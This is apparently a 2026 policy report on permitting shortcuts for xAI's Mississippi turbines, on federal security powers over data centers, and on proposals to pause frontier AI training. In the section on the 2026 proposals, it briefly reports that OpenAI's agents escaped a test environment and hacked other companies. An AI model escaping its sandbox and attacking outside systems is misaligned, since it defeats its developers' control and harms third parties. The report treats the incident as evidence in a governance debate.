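The first turbines arrived on August 1, 2025. There were 18 by the end of that month and 27 by early January 2026. On January 15 the EPA restated its longstanding policy that such machines need a permit. The inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) shows that the company brought in 42 more between late March and mid-July, none with selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The public had trouble keeping track. In mid-April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, counted 33 turbines in an aerial photograph, but the inventory lists 37 as having arrived by then.

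xAI had meanwhile applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines. The Mississippi Free Press reported that the state permit board unanimously approved it in March 2026, over residents' objections. An xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week earlier (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*).

| | Temporary turbines | Permanent plant |
|---|---|---|
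| Number | 69 by mid-July 2026 | 41 |
| Capacity | About 1,770 megawatts | About 1,240 megawatts |
| Time to get the state's decision | Four days | About seven months |
| Public meeting before the decision | No | Yes |
| Turbines with SCR | 14 | All |
| Continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides | No | Yes |
| Nitrogen oxides per hour | 216 or 870 kilograms, by two estimates | Limit of about 47 kilograms |

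The exemption saved the company at least the seven months that the permit took. After that, supply problems rather than review delayed some of the permanent turbines, so on July 30, 2026, the state let 13 of the 14 turbines with SCR stay past their 12-month limit until the end of December. In the same order, the state agreed with the company that operating without permits had not broken Mississippi's rules.

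Most of the turbines without SCR arrived later and can stay until some time between March and July 2027, so the cleanest units will leave before many of the dirtiest.

### What the satellites measured

Two research teams used a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide every daylight hour. One team's paper, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared April to July 2026 with the same days in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide within five kilometers of the turbines rose by about half relative to the surrounding area. In data from a second satellite, this was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the country since 2020. The increase grew as turbines arrived, and the pollution drifted downwind. Two nearby power plants could not account for the increase.

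About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two thirds of them are in Tennessee, whose regulators had no part in Mississippi's decision, and 76 percent are non-Hispanic Black. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that has recently been active is 25 kilometers away.

The team estimates that the nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80 percent of them outside Mississippi. That figure is based on an inventory of the turbines, which puts their emissions at 216 kilograms an hour. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used the satellite images instead and found an average of 870 kilograms an hour after February. If the higher figure is right and deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the toll would be closer to 18 a year.

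The lower estimate looks more likely. It fits both smokestack tests of the same turbine model at another site and the amount of gas scheduled for delivery to Southaven. Gauld and colleagues multiplied their satellite readings by 1.78 because the same method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with monitors in their stacks. Even the lower estimate is more than four times the permanent plant's limit.

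Qiang and colleagues also explain how the "temporary" label weakens the case for pollution controls. Over one year on site, SCR on a new turbine prevents damage worth about 18 percent of what the SCR costs. Over 30 years, the prevented damage is worth about one and a half times the cost. A turbine that moves between temporary sites could therefore run for decades without SCR, because the equipment never looks worth buying for a single stay. If Mississippi counted only the harm inside its own borders, SCR would not pay for itself even over 30 years.

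When residents brought up the turbines during the state's review of the permanent plant, the state treated the turbines as outside the review's scope because they needed no construction permit. The county's draft ozone plan, which projects emissions through 2036, also omits them.

The power would still have harmed people's health after ordinary review. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health projects that the permitted plant will cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage a year. Buying power from the grid would have hurt people elsewhere. When sulfur dioxide and soot are counted, the temporary turbines do about as much damage per megawatt-hour as the regional grid, which still burns coal. They would do less damage if every turbine had selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

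### The lawsuit and the security claim

Mississippi's exemption letter did not rest on national security. The claim appeared in court almost a year later, when the turbines were already running.

The NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act on April 14, 2026, and in May asked the judge to halt the turbines while the case went on. Residents also filed a proposed class action over noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case and have it thrown out. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that Mississippi's governor and a Defense Department official back the company.

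The government called the data center "a matter of paramount national security" because the armed forces use Grok, xAI's chatbot. *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that follows AI lawsuits, reports that the Pentagon said in a declaration that Grok helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. Government lawyers also argued that because the executive branch enforces federal law, it can end any private lawsuit under the Clean Air Act that it objects to.

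Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case in October but refused to dismiss it. She reasoned that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state governments "decline to enforce" the act (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). Three days after that ruling became public, the government asked her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection.

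On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the lawsuit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The holding undercuts the exemption the whole fleet depends on, but it is not a final finding that xAI broke the law.

The NAACP is asking for penalties of $124,426 for each day of violation, or about $45 million a year if the court counts one violation a day. A year's delay costs a data center of only 100 megawatts about $550 million, according to the financial model cited earlier. A company could rationally build first and pay the fine. An order to stop the turbines would be a much stronger deterrent, and the government's security claim was meant to prevent such an order.

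### The 300-megawatt campus under each tool

Suppose the hypothetical campus needs nine months for zoning, seven for an air permit and twelve for a wetlands permit with an environmental assessment, with all three reviews running at the same time. The computer halls then take 24 months to build, so they are ready in month 36. The turbines arrive in month 36 and take six more months to install, so the campus opens in month 42.

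If officials finish the wetlands review in one month, zoning becomes the slowest approval and the halls are ready in month 33. The campus still opens in month 42 because the turbines aren't ready any earlier. If the developer already had turbines, as xAI did, the faster review would let the campus open three months sooner.

On federal land, the developer may avoid the zoning vote but has to win a lease. The Energy Department announced developers for its first two sites 15 months after naming the sites. With another year of review and two years of construction, the campus would open in month 51, nine months late, unless some steps overlap.

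A section 202(c) order like the one that gave Maryland's Wagner plant extra operating hours would help only once the turbines were running, so the campus would not open any sooner. The Energy Department would also have little reason to order a grid connection for the campus's own use, because a new customer makes a shortage worse. It would be more likely to order that the turbines' power be sent to other customers.

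A Defense Production Act loan could make the turbines cheaper without making them arrive sooner. A priority rating under the act, if the campus qualified for one, might bring them forward by a year, but another customer would then wait longer for its turbines. With the turbines a year early, the halls would finish last and the campus would open in month 36, or in month 33 if it also got the faster wetlands review.

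| Tool | Check removed or weakened | Who loses a say | What remains | Time plausibly saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster environmental review | Full study and time for public comment | Neighbors, tribes | Zoning, state air permit, lawsuits | None if turbines are late; about three months if they are ready |
| Federal land | County zoning vote, in many cases | Residents and county officials | Federal review, usually state air and water permits | None; perhaps nine months slower, but may avoid a ban |
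| Section 202(c) order | Some pollution limits during a shortage | State regulators, people downwind | Permit to build, court review | None before opening |
| Defense Production Act | Spending limit and notice to Congress; other buyers' place in line | Congressional committees, other customers | Every permit | About six months with a rating; none from a loan alone |
| "Mobile" turbine exemption, as in Southaven | Air permit, public comment, required controls | People downwind, including in another state | Lawsuits by citizens | At least seven months |

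The number of months saved depends on the assumptions, and a developer facing a two-year impact statement would gain more from a faster review. But the tool that does the most to reduce equipment delays leaves all permit requirements in place. The exemption that removed the most protection in practice did not require a national security claim.

### Secrecy

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before showing them a project. Officials in Memphis signed such agreements before xAI announced Colossus 1 in June 2024, and some city council members learned of the project only when the public did. The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used. The city gave up the next year, and the records showed that the data centers used more than a quarter of its water.

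A company has a decent reason for secrecy while it is looking for land, since sellers raise their prices when they know who is buying. That reason mostly disappears once the company applies for a permit. Secrecy can also provoke opposition. In 2025 officials in Pima County, Arizona, agreed to sell land for a data center without naming the company that would use it. Residents objected to the secrecy and to the project's demand for water and power, and Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to annex the site.

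Military secrecy is harder to challenge. xAI told an appeals court in October 2026 that the armed forces rely on Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026). To weigh that use against the pollution, a judge would need to know how much of the military's work depends on the Southaven turbines and whether it could move to another data center. That information may be classified. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but then the plaintiffs can't respond to it. Brown didn't have to settle the point because she based her ruling on the wording of the Clean Air Act. In a dispute like *Winter*, a judge would give the government's claims much more weight.

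### The costs of delay and of captured reviews

Supporters of faster approval can reply that delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. By the same financial model, the three months the hypothetical campus might save would be worth about $400 million to its owner. If the armed forces do depend on commercial AI, a late data center could also leave them short of computing power in a crisis. That risk is above zero, but nobody has put a credible dollar figure on it.

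Opponents can also use a review to delay a project for years, even if their legal case is weak. Justice Kavanaugh complained in *Seven County* that NEPA had become "a blunt and haphazard tool employed by project opponents". The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster permits, studied appeals court rulings on NEPA cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of the cases, but on average a case ended more than four years after the agency had approved the project.

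That is a good argument for short deadlines on reviews and lawsuits, but a weaker one for skipping the air permit in Southaven, where opponents did not take over the review. The board took about seven months to approve everything the company asked for, and it still imposed strict limits. Better controls would not necessarily have slowed the start either, because seven of the first eight turbines on the site in August 2025 came with SCR. There may not have been enough of those units for the whole fleet, but Qiang and colleagues estimate that running the cleanest turbines first would prevent 20 to 34 percent of the deaths without new equipment or loss of power.

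## Using security powers to slow or stop projects

Between 2024 and 2026, the US government used security powers to remove a Chinese-owned computing site, halt five offshore wind farms and prepare to force data centers off the grid. Judges let work resume on all five wind farms within six weeks. As of early December 2026, no federal power clearly lets officials stop an American company from training a dangerous AI model in its own data center.

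### A cryptocurrency mine beside a missile base

In June 2022, MineOne, a company owned mostly by Chinese nationals, bought 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, less than a mile from an Air Force base with nuclear missiles. It installed specialized computers there to mine cryptocurrency. On May 13, 2024, President Biden issued an order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), that required the company to remove its equipment and everything it had built within 90 days and to sell the land within 120 days.

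The government learned of the purchase from a public tip, according to the Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, investigated and objected to the location and to foreign-made equipment that could help with spying. It decided that no agreement with MineOne would be verifiable. Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* notes that no president had blocked a real estate deal before.

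Biden used section 721 of the Defense Production Act, part of the law that Trump has used to fund coal plants and power lines. Under section 721, a president needs "credible evidence" that a foreign owner might threaten national security, and must find that other laws are inadequate. The act bars courts from reviewing those findings, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind projects near a Navy site in Oregon, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

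The MineOne order let officials inspect hardware, software and data, interview employees and demand weekly reports. A government would need similar access to check that a company had paused AI training. But the order targeted the owner, not computing itself, so an American buyer acceptable to CFIUS could have opened a new data center on the same land.

### The offshore wind halt

On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department paused all five large wind farms under construction off the East Coast. The department's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* (2025) cites classified military reports and explains that turbines create radar "clutter", which can hide real targets and produce false ones. Interior relied on a rule that allows 90-day suspensions. It gave the developers no notice, no hearing and no details of the risk, according to Jones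 Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026).

All five developers sued, and by February 2, 2026, each had won a preliminary injunction. The government had asked the judges to defer to it on security, but they said it had not explained what was new after years of consultation with the military, or why construction had to stop while officials studied the problem. Interior also let completed turbines keep running, even though the danger it cited came from turbines in operation.

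The judges could read the classified report, according to NRDC's *Courts Blow Back the Trump Administration's Offshore Wind Freeze*, but did not find that it justified the halt. Judge Royce Lamberth wrote that "purportedly new classified information does not constitute a sufficient explanation", as quoted in WorkBoat's *Five for five*. The interior secretary's criticism of offshore wind for reasons unrelated to security added to his doubts (E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*). A White House spokesperson defended the pause as a security measure while calling wind energy "the scam of the century" (ClickOrlando's *Yet another judge rejects Trump effort to block offshore wind*, 2026).

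Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, had won an injunction against an earlier stop-work order in September 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum* reports that the developer had invested $5 billion and claimed to be losing $2 million a day. At that rate, the two halts, about 52 days in total, cost it roughly $100 million.

The rulings are preliminary, but the Justice Department did not appeal the second Revolution Wind injunction by the deadline. Storrow and Brugger (2026) suggest in *Permitting talks live on as DOJ declines to appeal ruling* that the department may have wanted to protect negotiations over a permitting bill.

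If the government halted a data center, it would probably have to answer the same questions: what it had learned, why that site was dangerous and why similar sites could keep running. It might be able to answer them with test results for a specific AI model, since the judges did not rule out stopping construction for security reasons.

### Wind farms on private land

The Defense Department also held up wind farms on private land by not finishing its reviews. Anyone planning a structure more than 200 feet tall must notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which cannot issue a clearance until the military has studied the security risk. The FAA cannot forbid construction, but lenders, insurers and local officials may insist on its clearance.

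The slowdown began in August 2025. By May 2026 it had stalled more than 100 wind projects with at least 29,000 megawatts of capacity, according to Holland & Hart's *The Freeze Thaws*. An industry group put the number at about 160, all on private land (Stevenson, 2026, *Pentagon blocking 160 wind farms, industry group says*). A defense official told the court that turbines can blind radar to small drones, and that the fighting in Ukraine and Iran had shown how much damage cheap drones can do.

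In August 2026 Judge Immergut, in *Renewable Northwest v. Hegseth*, ordered the reviews to resume. She ruled that the freeze violated the department's binding deadlines, including 75 days for a first review and 90 days for talks on reducing a project's risks. The law also requires the defense secretary to "demonstrate" that a project would cause specific kinds of harm. Her ruling did not question the danger from drones.

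The government compared its position to the Navy's in *Winter*, but Immergut rejected the comparison. The developers had not asked her to decide whether any wind farm was safe, and the military could still object to individual projects. Few data centers reach 200 feet, so most never go through this review. The review could still be a model for AI, because it lets officials object to one project on security grounds but requires evidence, a deadline and an attempt to fix the problem.

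### Moving data centers to backup power

The Energy Department has prepared to take data centers off the grid for short periods. In October 2026, demand in the mid-Atlantic was high for the season, and many power plants and lines were down for maintenance. PJM, the regional grid operator, asked for help on October 11 and received an emergency order that ran from October 13 to 16, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026). Under the order, PJM could direct backup generators to run as a last resort, just before or during the stage when utilities may have to cut customers off. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes this as moving large customers to backup power.

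Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the approach in January 2026 and issued several such orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act before October. In May, PJM asked him to let utilities disconnect data centers so that the centers would automatically switch to their own generators (Bryson (2026), in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*). Its June request covered sites that draw at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026).

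The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), issued in July, says PJM came close to using the power on the evening of July 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) finds it unclear how much backup generators have run in response to emergencies.

A 300-megawatt data center with enough diesel generators could comply with such an order without shutting down any computers. The hypothetical campus has its own turbines, so the order would barely affect it. The orders therefore protect the grid for a few hours but don't give the government control over what the computers do.

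The July order exempts generators that serve a critical need, including those at defense facilities. A company might claim the exemption for a data center that does some military work, so citing security could also help the company avoid an emergency order.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, was an attempt to keep track of the largest AI projects inside the United States. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies above certain thresholds, which Commerce could later change:

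| Subject of the report | Threshold | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Training plans, security measures, who holds the weights, safety test results |
| AI model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training | The same |
| Computing cluster in one data center | Theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast internal connections | Location and total computing power |

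A cluster at the threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. The threshold therefore applied to sites that could train a reportable model fairly quickly. A cluster needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach it. That many chips draw about 150 megawatts with cooling and other equipment, so the hypothetical campus would have had to report.

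The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information to judge whether industry can meet defense needs. The Biden administration used the act to obtain reports from leading AI developers by early 2024. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but it never finalized the rule.

Critics objected that Congress wrote the act to increase production, not to supervise a commercial technology. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the order a wish list of red tape. Some critics worried that trade secrets would leak, or pointed out that better training methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. Supporters could reply that the armed forces rely on commercial AI, so its security is part of the industrial base. That is a good argument for asking who holds the weights and how well they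 protect them, but a weaker one for permanently requiring reports on safety tests, some of which have little to do with supplying the military.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Even while it was in force, officials could not have used it to stop a training run, whatever the reports showed.

### Powers to compel, inform and forbid

A government can compel a company to do something, require it to provide information, or forbid it to continue. Most of the powers used to speed up data centers compel or pay companies to supply something. A pause requires the power to forbid, and preferably enough information to know when to use it.

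| Power | Compel | Inform | Forbid | Could it pause a US-owned AI project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract priority and allocation | Serve defense orders first | Surveys of industry | Limit the use of scarce goods and facilities | Perhaps, during a shortage that affects defense |
| Emergency economic powers | Direct dealings with foreign parties | Demand records of those dealings | Block the dealings | Only by cutting off foreign money, equipment or customers |
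| Foreign investment review | Sell property, remove equipment | Inspections | Block a purchase | No, unless a foreign investor is involved |
| Electricity orders | Run generators | Reports on their use | Perhaps cut off grid power in a shortage | For a short time, and only if the site lacks its own power |
| Conditions on land or loans | Whatever the company accepts | The same | The same | Yes, if the contract says so |

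Federal regulations on the Defense Production Act's allocation power let officials issue a "directive" that requires a company to stop producing an item or to use a facility for something else. Directives are for cases where supplies fall short of defense needs, not for dangerous technology as such. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power to restrict exports of masks and gloves.

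The government might use this power indirectly. Suppose an AI model had found serious flaws in military software, and the armed forces needed computing to fix them. Officials could order the hypothetical campus to spend 60 days on that work, which would interrupt any training there. Under the financial model cited earlier, a 60-day delay would cost the owner about $270 million, and the government would have to pay for the computing it used. If the computers then sat idle, a judge would have good reason to think the military need was a pretext.

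The emergency economic law behind Trump's bulk-power order applies only to dealings that involve a foreign interest, and only when the threat comes largely from abroad, so a threat from an American company's own model would not qualify. But advanced AI chips often come from Taiwan, and some developers have foreign investors. A president could perhaps delay a project by blocking an import or an investment if he could identify a related foreign threat.

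Executive Order 14110 used the same law to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. That proposal fit the law better than an attempt to stop a domestic project would.

The Energy Department can direct the "delivery" of power under section 202(c), so during a shortage it could try to send a data center's supply to other customers. That would be hard to justify if the real concern was the AI model, especially after the *Michigan* ruling, which requires a specific grid risk that demands immediate action. The Congressional Research Service found no order since 2000 that made a power plant cut its output.

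If the president declared a grid security emergency over a cyberattack, the Department of Energy could issue orders to users of critical electric infrastructure for up to 15 days at a time. It could plausibly order a data center to shut down if an AI system running there was attacking the grid, but the law would not help if the system was designing a biological weapon.

The government can attach much stricter conditions to federal land and loans, because the company agrees to them. A lease could let the government suspend a training run after a failed test, which would go further than the model evaluations in Biden's Executive Order 14141. But the planned federal sites at Paducah, Savannah River and Fort Bliss total only about 2,900 megawatts, compared with 48,500 megawatts of planned data centers in PJM's region alone. A developer who disliked the terms could build on private land. The government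 also could not add such a condition to a signed lease unless the lease allowed it.

Closing one data center under any of these powers might delay a dangerous AI project only briefly, because the company can save a partly trained model and continue training it in another data center. Local moratoriums have the same limit. An effective pause would have to apply to the company and the training run, wherever the computers are.

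### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 focused on companies and their models. OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans in June, eight days apart. Under OpenAI's plan, an outside evaluator could not stop a company from releasing a model, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

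On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

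A statement signed by AI workers asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also backed the idea as a company.

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Six companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and although the audits could reveal a danger, they do not give the government legal power to stop it.

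Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Blocking training would address dangers that arise before a release, as in OpenAI's July incident. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

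On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the dangers.

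The lawsuit does not require a security power, but it faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, which is hard to do when the harm is a future catastrophe. A judge may also hesitate to settle national AI policy under a state business law. The Justice Department could argue that a halt would harm national security, as it did when the NAACP tried to stop xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

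### Regulatory capture and abuse

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large AI companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. A company with billions in revenue can pay for testing and audits more easily than a new rival can. Established companies also know the officials who would write the tests.

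The charge is partly right, but it applies to some of Amodei's ideas more than others. A license for every AI developer would protect the largest companies, but a waiting period for much stronger models would mostly slow those companies, including Anthropic, and could give smaller rivals time to catch up. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models and letting independent experts write the tests.

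The power to block training could also be abused for political ends. The Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. A president who could stop training by citing a secret threat might use that power against a company that had refused a contract. The wind cases make this worry more credible. Anthropic warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power" in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

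A good law could guard against both dangers. Like the law on wind farms and military radar, it could define the harm, require officials to demonstrate it and set a deadline. It could also require a quick hearing before a judge and, unless secrecy is essential, public test results.

### Whether the security argument works both ways

The case for fast-tracking AI data centers depends on the assumption that AI models could help decide a war. If so, a model that its developer cannot control, or that an enemy could steal, is also a security problem. On this view, a government that treats a data center as vital to security when it needs a permit must also do so when the models there fail a safety test. The escape of OpenAI's agents shows that developers can lose control of their systems.

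This is a good policy argument, but the law treats building a project and stopping one differently. A company that has to stop work loses money every day and can sue at once. Immergut treated such losses as irreparable because the developers could not recover damages from the federal government. Neighbors of a fast-tracked project often have to wait for final approval and then prove that it injures them. The five wind halts lasted six weeks or less, while the Campbell coal plant stayed open for more than 15 months before a court rejected the first order to keep it running.

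Different kinds of cases move at different speeds, so the comparison is rough. Still, the government would need better evidence to stop a data center than it has usually needed to speed one up. It would have a stronger case if independent tests had found a specific danger and the company had refused to fix it.

The agencies that would make the decision also have reasons to want construction to continue. The Energy Department leases land for AI campuses and wants them to open, and the Justice Department defended xAI's turbines in court. The Energy Department does not always put data centers first, since it also agreed to an order letting PJM move them to backup power. But that order protected the grid without stopping AI work. An agency with no construction targets would be a better judge of whether to halt training.

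The hardest objection to a pause is competition, because any one company that pauses may fall behind its rivals. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but does not want to be the only one. A federal rule could solve this among American companies, though not with China. The American lead in computing might leave room for a wait of 60 to 90 days, but a long pause by the United States alone would be much riskier.

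Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the two governments do not trust each other, each would need ways to check that the other was complying. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images cannot show whether a data center is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Each country would have to know what its own largest clusters were being used for before it could prove its compliance to the other. The reports required by Order 14110 would have given the United States some of this information.
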